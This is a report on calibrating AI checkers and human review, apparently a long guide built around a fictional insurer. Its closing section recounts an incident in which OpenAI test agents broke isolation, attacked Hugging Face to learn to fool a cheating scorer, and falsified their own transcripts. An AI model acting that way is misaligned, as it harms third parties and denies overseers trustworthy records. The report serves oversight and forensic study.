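Suppose the sample of 3,000 happens to contain 200 flagged drafts instead of the expected 182, and people find 130 faulty drafts in it, or 4.33%. Because of the extra flagged drafts, the sample probably has too many faulty ones. The best λ for the insurer is about 0.52, which lowers the estimate to 4.03%. The original method always uses a λ of 1, which lowers the estimate too far, to 3.75%.

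With 3,000 random labels, the original method has a margin of ±0.7 points, no better than ignoring the checker. The checker misjudges 3.7% of drafts, almost as many as are actually faulty, so using its verdicts adds about as much noise as it removes. With the best λ, the margin is about ±0.5 points.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the method reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. The insurer's correlation is 0.63, so it needs about 40% fewer labels than a simple random audit would.

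Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of this type can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when the best models judged much weaker ones. This limit applies when people label a random sample. The insurer can exceed it with its weighted sample because it uses the checker's verdicts to choose which drafts people read.

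PPI++ can also do worse than human labels alone. It is sure to improve on them only with very many labels, although its supporters said it always does. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that the method uses the same human labels both to calculate its result and to estimate how useful the AI verdicts are, and with few labels that estimate may be wrong. For measurements that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between AI verdicts and human labels is greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 27 labels, that threshold is 0.2.

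This exact threshold doesn't apply to the insurer, because faults are yes-or-no outcomes, but the insurer faces the same problem. A random sample of 100 drafts would contain about four faults, too few to estimate a correlation. Mani and colleagues also found that using all the labels both to choose λ and to estimate the rate makes the margin look too small. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to choose λ for the other avoids this.

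When the labelled cases are a random sample, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for large samples and tests it on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The calibration set for each pair of models was the human votes on a tenth of the comparisons, which was fewer than 50 votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The AI judges in this test were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and poor judges reduce the precision of the Rogan–Gladen correction more than that of PPI++.

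If the insurer reuses old labels, prediction-powered inference has the same weakness as the weighted sample. When the fault rate rises from 4% to 8%, the original method estimates the rate at 7.1% and PPI++ estimates it at 5.6%.

### Choosing which cases go to a person

The calibration set can also help the insurer choose the score at which the checker flags a draft. Suppose the labels lead to these estimates:

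| Flag from score | Flags a month | Reading time | Faults missed | Faulty share of passed drafts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 2,800 | 233 hours | 1,900 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 6,080 | 507 hours | 800 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 1,333 hours | 400 | 0.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 6 to 4 would catch 400 more faults, but handlers would have to read 9,920 more drafts, or about 25 for each fault. If each reading costs $5, the insurer would pay about $124 per additional fault. This might be worthwhile for refusals but not for acknowledgements of a claim, so the insurer could set a different threshold for each type of letter.

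The insurer shouldn't trust the model's reported confidence without checking it. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested thresholds that used this confidence without correction, with GPT-4 as the judge and a target of 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, the judge missed the target in all 1,000 runs.

Some methods choose a confidence threshold that guarantees a level of agreement with people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the strictest threshold, so the judge decides only the cases it is most confident about. The method uses the human labels to calculate an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with people in those cases, then loosens the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the chosen limit. Cases the judge isn't confident about go to a stronger model, and if no model is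 confident enough, the system gives no verdict. In practice, cases without a verdict would go to a person.

Jung and colleagues used 500 human labels and accepted a 10% risk that the threshold would miss the target. On a set of summaries, their method met a target of 90% agreement in 91% of 1,000 runs. Choosing the threshold that just met the target on the calibration set, without an upper bound, succeeded in only 48% of runs with GPT-4. However, the method with the guarantee gave a verdict on only 56% of cases. If the insurer's checker did the same, people would have to read about 44,000 drafts a month.

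The undecided cases were at least the right ones to send to people. On Chatbot Arena, human reviewers agreed with each other 82% of the time on cases the system left undecided, compared with 90% on cases it decided.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) scores each possible threshold for the judge on a calibration set. If the limit is 10% errors, each correct verdict that passes the threshold adds 0.1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The judge uses the loosest threshold with a score of at least 1. With this limit, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

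This is a weaker promise than the one from Jung and colleagues. It limits the average error over many possible calibration sets, while theirs limits the chance of getting an unlucky one. Suppose the insurer wants at most 1% of passed drafts to be faulty, and finds 17 faults among 2,000 of them:

- Under the budget rule, the 1,983 sound drafts add 19.83 and the 17 faults take away 16.83. This leaves 3, so the threshold is acceptable.
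- Under the stricter rule, the upper bound on the faulty share is about 1.2% at 90% confidence, so the threshold fails. The insurer would probably need more than 6,000 labelled passes to show that the share is below 1%.

Both guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same mix of cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs. This is encouraging, but different chatbots' answers to similar questions differ less than ordinary insurance claims differ from those made after a flood.

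*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that a guarantee of agreement does not certify correctness and that human oversight remains important when the stakes are high. Most of the research concerns which of two answers people prefer, though *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends it to factual questions, which are closer to the insurer's. The guarantee also applies only to accepted cases as a whole, so if 1% of passed letters are faulty overall, 10% of those about one rare type of policy could still be faulty.

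### When a calibration expires

A calibration applies to one checker using one set of criteria on one kind of work. If any of these changes, the old error rates may be wrong, which would make the corrected fault rate wrong too.

Scores can shift when a different model becomes the checker. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that scores for single answers are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons between two answers. A threshold of 6 may therefore be too strict or too lenient for the new checker. The insurer can find out by running it on drafts that people have already labelled.

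A new checker's results on the weighted sample have to be weighted too. The old checker caught 526 of the 543 faults in the sample, and the 17 it missed stand for 800 in the full month. If the new checker catches 95% of the faults that the old one caught and 20% of those it missed, it will catch 93% of the faults in the sample, but its true sensitivity is only 80%.

The checker may be better at judging one model's work than another's. Suppose the insurer updates its worker and the fault rate stays at 4%, but the new faults are subtler and the checker catches only 60% of them. The flag rate falls to 5.28%, which the old calibration converts to an estimated fault rate of 3.0%, so the insurer would wrongly conclude that the update had removed a quarter of the faults.

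*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Two AI judges assessed answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma.

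The correction made the error worse because it divides by J, and a small J magnifies the mismatch when the calibration doesn't fit one of the models. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. When a judge is this poor, the best response may be to make a weaker claim or use a better judge.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two, with margins of error. A large difference is a good reason not to share a calibration, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. The insurer should therefore label some of each new worker's drafts before comparing the new version with the old one.

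A change in the kinds of fault can invalidate the Rogan–Gladen correction, even though a change in the fault rate alone doesn't. Suppose the checker catches 90% of faults in motor claims and 60% in water damage claims. If two thirds of the faults are in motor claims, its overall sensitivity is 80%. After a winter of burst pipes, two thirds of the faults might be in water damage claims, which would lower its sensitivity to 70% even though the checker itself hadn't changed.

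The insurer can avoid this by keeping a separate error rate for each type of claim and weighting the rates by the current mix of claims. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method for judges whose performance varies between types of output. The drawback is that each type needs enough labels of its own.

When the criteria change, people have to relabel the drafts that the change affects. For example, if the insurer decides that refusal letters must name the relevant policy clause, some drafts that people labelled as sound are now faulty. Running the checker again on the old set would compare its verdicts with outdated labels.

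If the insurer trains its worker to avoid the checker's flags, the flag rate may fall because the worker has learned to write better letters or because it has learned what the checker overlooks. Badshah and colleagues mention a known example, in which models trained on the verdicts of AI judges that favor long answers become wordy. Choosing the prompt that gets the fewest flags can have the same effect without any training.

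The old sensitivity figure is then almost certainly too high, because the faults that remain are those that got past the checker. The insurer needs new human labels after each round of training, and must not use them in training.

### Triggers for a new calibration

The insurer can write down in advance what should lead to a new calibration:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New checker model, prompt or settings | Run the new checker on drafts that people have labelled, and reset the threshold |
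| New worker model or prompt | Label a sample of the new worker's drafts |
| New type of policy, or a large shift in the mix of claims | Reweight the error rates, and label more drafts of the types with few labels |
| Revised criteria | Relabel the affected drafts, then run the checker on them again |
| Training or prompt selection based on the checker's verdicts | Label new drafts after each round |
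| Flag rate moves by more than half a point | Label a new sample of flagged and passed drafts |
| Verdicts change on a fixed set of old drafts | Find out whether the vendor has changed the model |
| Ten or more faults in a monthly sample of 500 passed drafts | Repeat the full calibration |

With 100,000 drafts a month, chance would rarely move the flag rate by more than 0.15 points, so a change of half a point has a real cause. The flag rate doesn't show the cause, and it can stay the same while the checker gets worse, for example if the checker misses more faults but raises more false alarms.

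Running the checker on the fixed set of old drafts takes no human time, so the insurer can do it every week. This would also reveal a change that the vendor hasn't announced. A few verdicts may differ from one run to the next, so the insurer should first measure how many normally do.

The monthly sample of passed drafts takes about 42 hours to read and is the only trigger in the table based on a direct search for new misses. It normally contains about four faults, and would contain ten or more by chance in only about 1% of months. However, if the checker began to miss twice as many faults, the sample would reach ten in only about a third of months. The insurer should therefore also add up the faults found over several months, and repeat the full calibration at fixed intervals even if nothing has triggered it.

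## How should the human review be organised?

The insurer estimates its checker's errors from human labels. If reviewers tend to agree with whatever the AI decided, the checker will look better than it is. An organisation that only tells people to approve or reject AI output should expect this.

### What goes wrong when people approve AI output

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a trial to measure it among physicians. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. One randomly assigned group got the model's advice unchanged, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. *Automation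 Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often AI help corrected physicians and how often it misled them. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up only 23 right ones. When physicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI, but in only 2 of 25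 if they didn't. A checker that cites page numbers for its verdicts could mislead the insurer's handlers in the same way.

Disagreeing with an AI also takes more work than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes an endocrinologist who considers a thyroid nodule benign although an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the AI is right. The article calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems.

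That article presents an argument rather than measurements. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured a mild version of the effect in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Spotting a misread exclusion in an insurance letter also requires understanding rules.

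Handlers can work hard and still miss a fault, and the insurer can't judge their review by asking how sure they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their success at finding defects varied between tasks, but their confidence hardly did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

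Careful review gets harder as the number of requests grows. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. Time pressure may affect how bad the errors are more than how often they occur. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support, and in about 7% of them the experts abandoned an accurate judgment after wrong advice. This was no more common under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

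People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search (for example, looking for weapons in X-rays of bags). When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was no target, though their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Expertise did not clearly reduce the effect. In some earlier experiments, miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% just because targets became rarer.

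Reading letters is a different task, so nobody knows how large this effect would be at the insurer. Even a moderate effect would matter, because a sample of 2,000 passed drafts contains only about 17 faults. If reviewers missed 30% of them, they would find 12. The insurer would then estimate that its checker misses about 560 faults a month instead of 800 and has a sensitivity of 85% instead of 80%.

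*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks. These experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in a working office.

### Written criteria and a pilot

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a good example of careful human review in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They needed human labels for 2,458 cases, each pairing an AI's output with one criterion. They first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as those that depended on personal taste or missing information. They then tested several professional teams on a pilot set and chose the most accurate for each domain. Before the main labelling began, they trained these teams further and revised the guidelines to prevent the errors found in the pilot.

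The insurer's reviewers should answer separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the letter applies the right exclusion and whether the sum is correct, because "Is this letter acceptable?" is too vague. Each question needs examples of a clear pass and a clear fail, plus a borderline case with the reason for the decision. Reviewers also need an option to say that the file doesn't contain enough information.

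The choice of reviewers matters too. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they overlooked fewer errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks to limit fatigue, and choosing reviewers who have relevant expertise and don't benefit when the AI's output is approved. A handler whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly therefore shouldn't label the calibration set.

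### A blind first judgment

In blind review, the reviewer judges a draft before seeing the checker's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations, in which people who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them. Language models scored significantly higher when evaluated against the resulting labels. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, so the insurer might not save time by showing reviewers the checker's verdict first. The tasks were subjective, and the effect may be smaller for something like a wrong sum.

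The queue mustn't reveal the verdict either, so the insurer should shuffle together the 1,000 flagged and 2,000 passed drafts in its calibration set. This also makes faults less rare, since about 18% of the drafts in the mixed queue are faulty, compared with less than 1% of the passed drafts alone.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that blind labelling leaves experts unsupported, which makes labels for complex criteria hard to produce and interpret. The insurer can give reviewers a searchable claim file and the relevant policy clauses, as long as the checker's verdict doesn't influence which passages they see.

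The handlers who process flagged letters every day aim instead to get each letter right. They can record a first judgment, then read the checker's reasons and make a final decision. Other signals may help at that point. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

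### Two reviewers and Cohen's kappa

A second reviewer should judge a random share of the calibration set, perhaps a fifth, without seeing the first reviewer's answers. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of drafts on which they give the same verdict. However, two people who call nearly everything sound will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

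Expected agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own share of "faulty" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 200 drafts from the mixed queue:

| | B: faulty | B: sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: faulty | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| A: sound | 12 | 152 | 164 |
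| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

A and B agree on 180 of the 200 drafts, or 90%. A calls 18% of the drafts faulty and B calls 20% faulty. By chance, both would say "faulty" for 0.18 × 0.20 = 3.6% of drafts and "sound" for 0.82 × 0.80 = 65.6%, so the expected agreement is 69.2%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.68.

Peng and colleagues reported almost the same raw agreement, 90.4%, but a kappa of 0.81. Their two verdicts were more evenly balanced, so chance explained less of the agreement. When faults are rare, chance explains more of it. If two reviewers agreed on 992 of 1,000 passed drafts and each called nine faulty, but only five of these were the same drafts, kappa would be 0.55. Despite their 99.2% agreement, they would have disagreed about eight of the 13 drafts that at least one of them called faulty.

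A low kappa can also come from an overly fine scale. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people using a five-level scale agreed on 68% of cases, with a kappa of 0.54. The paper attributes the low agreement to the scale rather than the annotators, and bases its figures on a two-way distinction.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because they may make the same mistakes. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same AI suggestions.

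### Settling disagreements

A third person, such as a senior claims expert, should decide the cases where the two reviewers disagree. This adjudicator should see both reviewers' reasons but not the checker's verdict.

Peng and colleagues settled disagreements by going back to the evidence. They then scored the original human labels against the settled ones using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on met and unmet criteria. The human labels scored 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding tasks, while the best AI judges scored 94.7% and 89.4%. A single human label was therefore about as error-prone as the best model's verdict, which is a strong reason to get second readings.

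The adjudicator should also record why the reviewers disagreed, because the remedy depends on the cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|
| One reviewer overlooked something | Record one label and tell the reviewer |
| The criterion is unclear | Rewrite it and relabel the affected drafts |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Label the draft as undecidable |
| Experts understand the case and the criterion but still disagree | Keep both labels |

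Experts might disagree about whether a leak that went unnoticed for two weeks was "gradual". With only one label, the checker could be marked wrong for a verdict that half of the experts share. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three people label each item and the majority decides. If all three differ, the item gets no label, which happened for 2 of 478 items. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) used additional annotators for two extremely subjective criteria.

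If the insurer's experts agree that 3.7% of drafts are faulty and remain split on another 0.6%, the insurer can report a fault rate of 3.7% to 4.3%. But each customer needs one decision, so the insurer also needs a rule for disputed claims, such as deciding in the customer's favour.

Reviewers should learn about their mistakes, but telling them the right answer after every draft might make them miss more errors. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger bias towards "nothing there" in studies that gave feedback after every trial, perhaps because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Those studies may also have differed from the others in other ways. A monthly discussion of disputed drafts would avoid the problem.

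The adjudicator's decisions can also lead to better criteria for the checker, but clearer wording doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 health conversations. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. When the insurer reruns its checker with new criteria, it should therefore look especially at drafts whose correct verdict has changed.

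### Planted cases

Planted cases can reveal faults that both reviewers miss, which second readings don't. Many countries require planted cases in airport security, where a system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was a test, and the system records the share of inserted threats that each screener detects.

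*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that this share averaged 88% at a European airport. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners who fall below a minimum, and these screeners must pass a test before they resume work.

The insurer could plant letters with known faults among the drafts its staff review. If reviewers found 50 of 60 planted faults, their sensitivity would be about 83%, give or take 9 percentage points. At that rate, they would find about 14 of the 17 faults in the sample of passed drafts, and the insurer could estimate the true number by dividing 14 by 0.83. With ten reviewers, each would see only six planted faults, far too few to rank the reviewers.

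This correction works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained visible artefacts or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun placed on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags. Screeners who learn to spot such oddities could score well without being good at finding real weapons.

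The insurer can make planted letters more realistic by copying faults from old claims and changing the names and dates consistently throughout the file. Faults that reviewers have already caught are probably still too easy to find, so adding faults that came to light only through customer complaints can help make the test harder.

The insurer should also plant letters without faults, because a reviewer who calls every letter faulty would catch every planted fault. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

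Planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In another experiment, students searched for both T and O. Those whose extra displays contained only one of the letters got no better at finding the other. An insurer that plants only wrong sums may therefore not help its reviewers find misread exclusions.

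The main reason to plant cases is still measurement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The audit trail should mark each planted letter in a field that reviewers can't see, so that the insurer can leave it out of the fault rate and keep it from reaching a customer.

### When the criteria shift

People's standards change as they see more outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift" after watching nine people build automated checks for a language model's outputs. Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later required only that most items be proper nouns. One participant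 gave some outputs bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades.

Later work found similar changes among experts. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed a chatbot's answers and an AI judge's ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings were so unstable that only a shift of more than 4.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale clearly showed a real change of opinion.

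Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings. The ideas it selected for the second round seemed better, but the improvement disappeared after the researchers corrected for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. Claim letters are easier to judge than research ideas, but the insurer can use the same method by putting 50 old drafts back into the queue every few months. If reviewers call more of them faulty than before, the reviewers have become stricter.

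Some shifts improve the standard because reviewers have noticed a problem nobody anticipated. Others lower it to what the AI happens to produce, as the change from "all" to "most" might have done. The accountable owner should therefore approve each change.

Old labels remain usable if the insurer stores the answer to each criterion separately, along with the version of the criterion and of the draft. Reviewers then need to recheck only the answers that a change could affect:

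| Change to a criterion | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording, same meaning | A small sample, to confirm that the answers stay the same |
| Stricter | Drafts that met the old version |
| Looser | Drafts that failed the old version |
| New criterion | All drafts, but only on this criterion |
| Dropped criterion | Nothing, but recalculate the overall verdicts |

Suppose 90 of the 3,000 labelled drafts failed because the sum was slightly off, and the insurer decides to allow rounding differences. At ten minutes each, rechecking those 90 takes 15 hours, while relabelling all 3,000 would take 500. The insurer should add the new answers without overwriting the old ones, so that it can still reproduce March's figures. If it wants to compare March with June, it should judge both months by the same version of the criteria.

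### What the review costs

Reading a draft takes about five minutes, but answering every criterion and writing down the reasons might bring this to ten. A month with a full calibration would then look like this:

| Task | Cases | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review of all flagged drafts | 6,080 | 1,013 |
| Calibration labels | 3,000 | 500 |
| Second review of a fifth of the calibration set | 600 | 100 |
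| Adjudication, if reviewers disagree on one in ten | 60 | 10 |
| Planted cases, half of them sound | 120 | 20 |
| Total | | 1,643 |

This work requires about ten full-time people. The calibration set includes 1,000 flagged drafts that handlers have to review anyway, so using one blind reading for both purposes would save 167 hours. The insurer can also run the full calibration every three months and, in the months between, rely on its smaller sample of passed drafts, which takes 83 hours to review.

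The insurer should then reduce false alarms, which take up 480 hours a month. If a better checker passed 98.5% of sound drafts instead of 97%, and still caught as many faults, the insurer would save 240 of these hours. It could also have the worker redraft flagged acknowledgements instead of sending them to handlers.

The sample of passed drafts should be among the last parts of the review that the insurer cuts, because it is the only regular search for new misses. Halving the time per case would appear to save the most hours, but reviewers would be less likely to notice details such as a plumber's report on page 14.

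The insurer needs about ten people for this review, compared with about 100 to read every draft as carefully. Small organisations would find the review harder to afford. A firm with 5,000 drafts a month would get only about 300 flags, which take 50 hours to review, but it would need as many calibration labels as the insurer to measure its checker equally well. Producing those labels would take 500 hours, more than half the time needed to read every draft. Such a firm may have to accept a wider margin of error, build up its labels over several months, or have people read all of its refusals and skip the checker for those.

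Another objection is that human review is mostly ceremonial. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a Lancet article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary with four conditions for avoiding this. Reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Without these, reviewers may also take the blame for failures they could not prevent. The insurer can check the first three conditions by looking at training, workloads and override rules, but it needs planted cases and blind second readings to learn whether reviewers catch faults.

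Human review might make decisions worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform people who use the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. The insurer can test this by having an adjudicator judge 100 cases in which a handler overruled the checker, without knowing who gave which verdict. If the checker was right in most of them, the insurer should retrain the handlers or stop letting them overrule the checker on that type of letter. It would still need people to label the calibration set, because otherwise it couldn't tell when the checker was no longer more accurate than the handlers.

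## What happened when people had to rely on such records and checks?

The fictional insurer can design its records and reviews before anything goes wrong. In summer 2026, three outside investigators had to reconstruct a real attack by AI agents from whatever records had survived. Those records were so long that the investigators needed other AI agents to read them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

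In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of them impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer whose data might be affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack's peak.

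OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its records. They published their findings and a long account of their methods in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What the records contained

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts' combined length to 10,000 novels. The investigators also had a copy of the agents' main message board. Its 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

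Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for individual actions. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some broke off early, and in others the agent's working environment had reset and wiped its recent history.

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. METR found only small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. An earlier search for deception had missed these falsifications. The dedicated search that found them still missed several others, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

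Some evidence had disappeared before the attack began. In June, OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages in an internal software store. Their heavy use of the store caused an outage on July 4, and two days later OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement. Replacing the store was a reasonable way to fix a security problem, but OpenAI would have needed to copy the old contents first to preserve the evidence.

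### Testing the transcripts for completeness

At first, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To check their coverage, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three, though OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

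OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had searched for every agent in the tests that had used the main message board. With the larger set, the investigators learned for the first time that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries, and they could finally work out how the large joint projects had developed.

When the test was repeated with 100 new messages, an AI analyst found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For another six, it identified the agent, or an agent whose script had produced the message, but not the action. Most of these six fell in a period that the transcript did not cover. The analyst could not trace the last message at all.

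METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The first conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true figure just under 95%. The second has a wider margin of error, from about 86% to 97%, but it is consistent with a separate estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity.

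The test compares two records from different systems, as the insurer would compare its audit trail with its mail system. It can reveal a missing transcript only if the agent's messages are on the board, so it would not detect a missing transcript from an agent that only read the board.

The test also cannot reveal messages that the agents sent elsewhere or deleted. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through the software store, but METR did not check this carefully. Agents also shared some files through outside services. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any way that matters, but can't rule this out.

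### Checking the reconstructed times

To work out when things happened, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server. They estimated the times of other actions based on where those actions fell between these moments.

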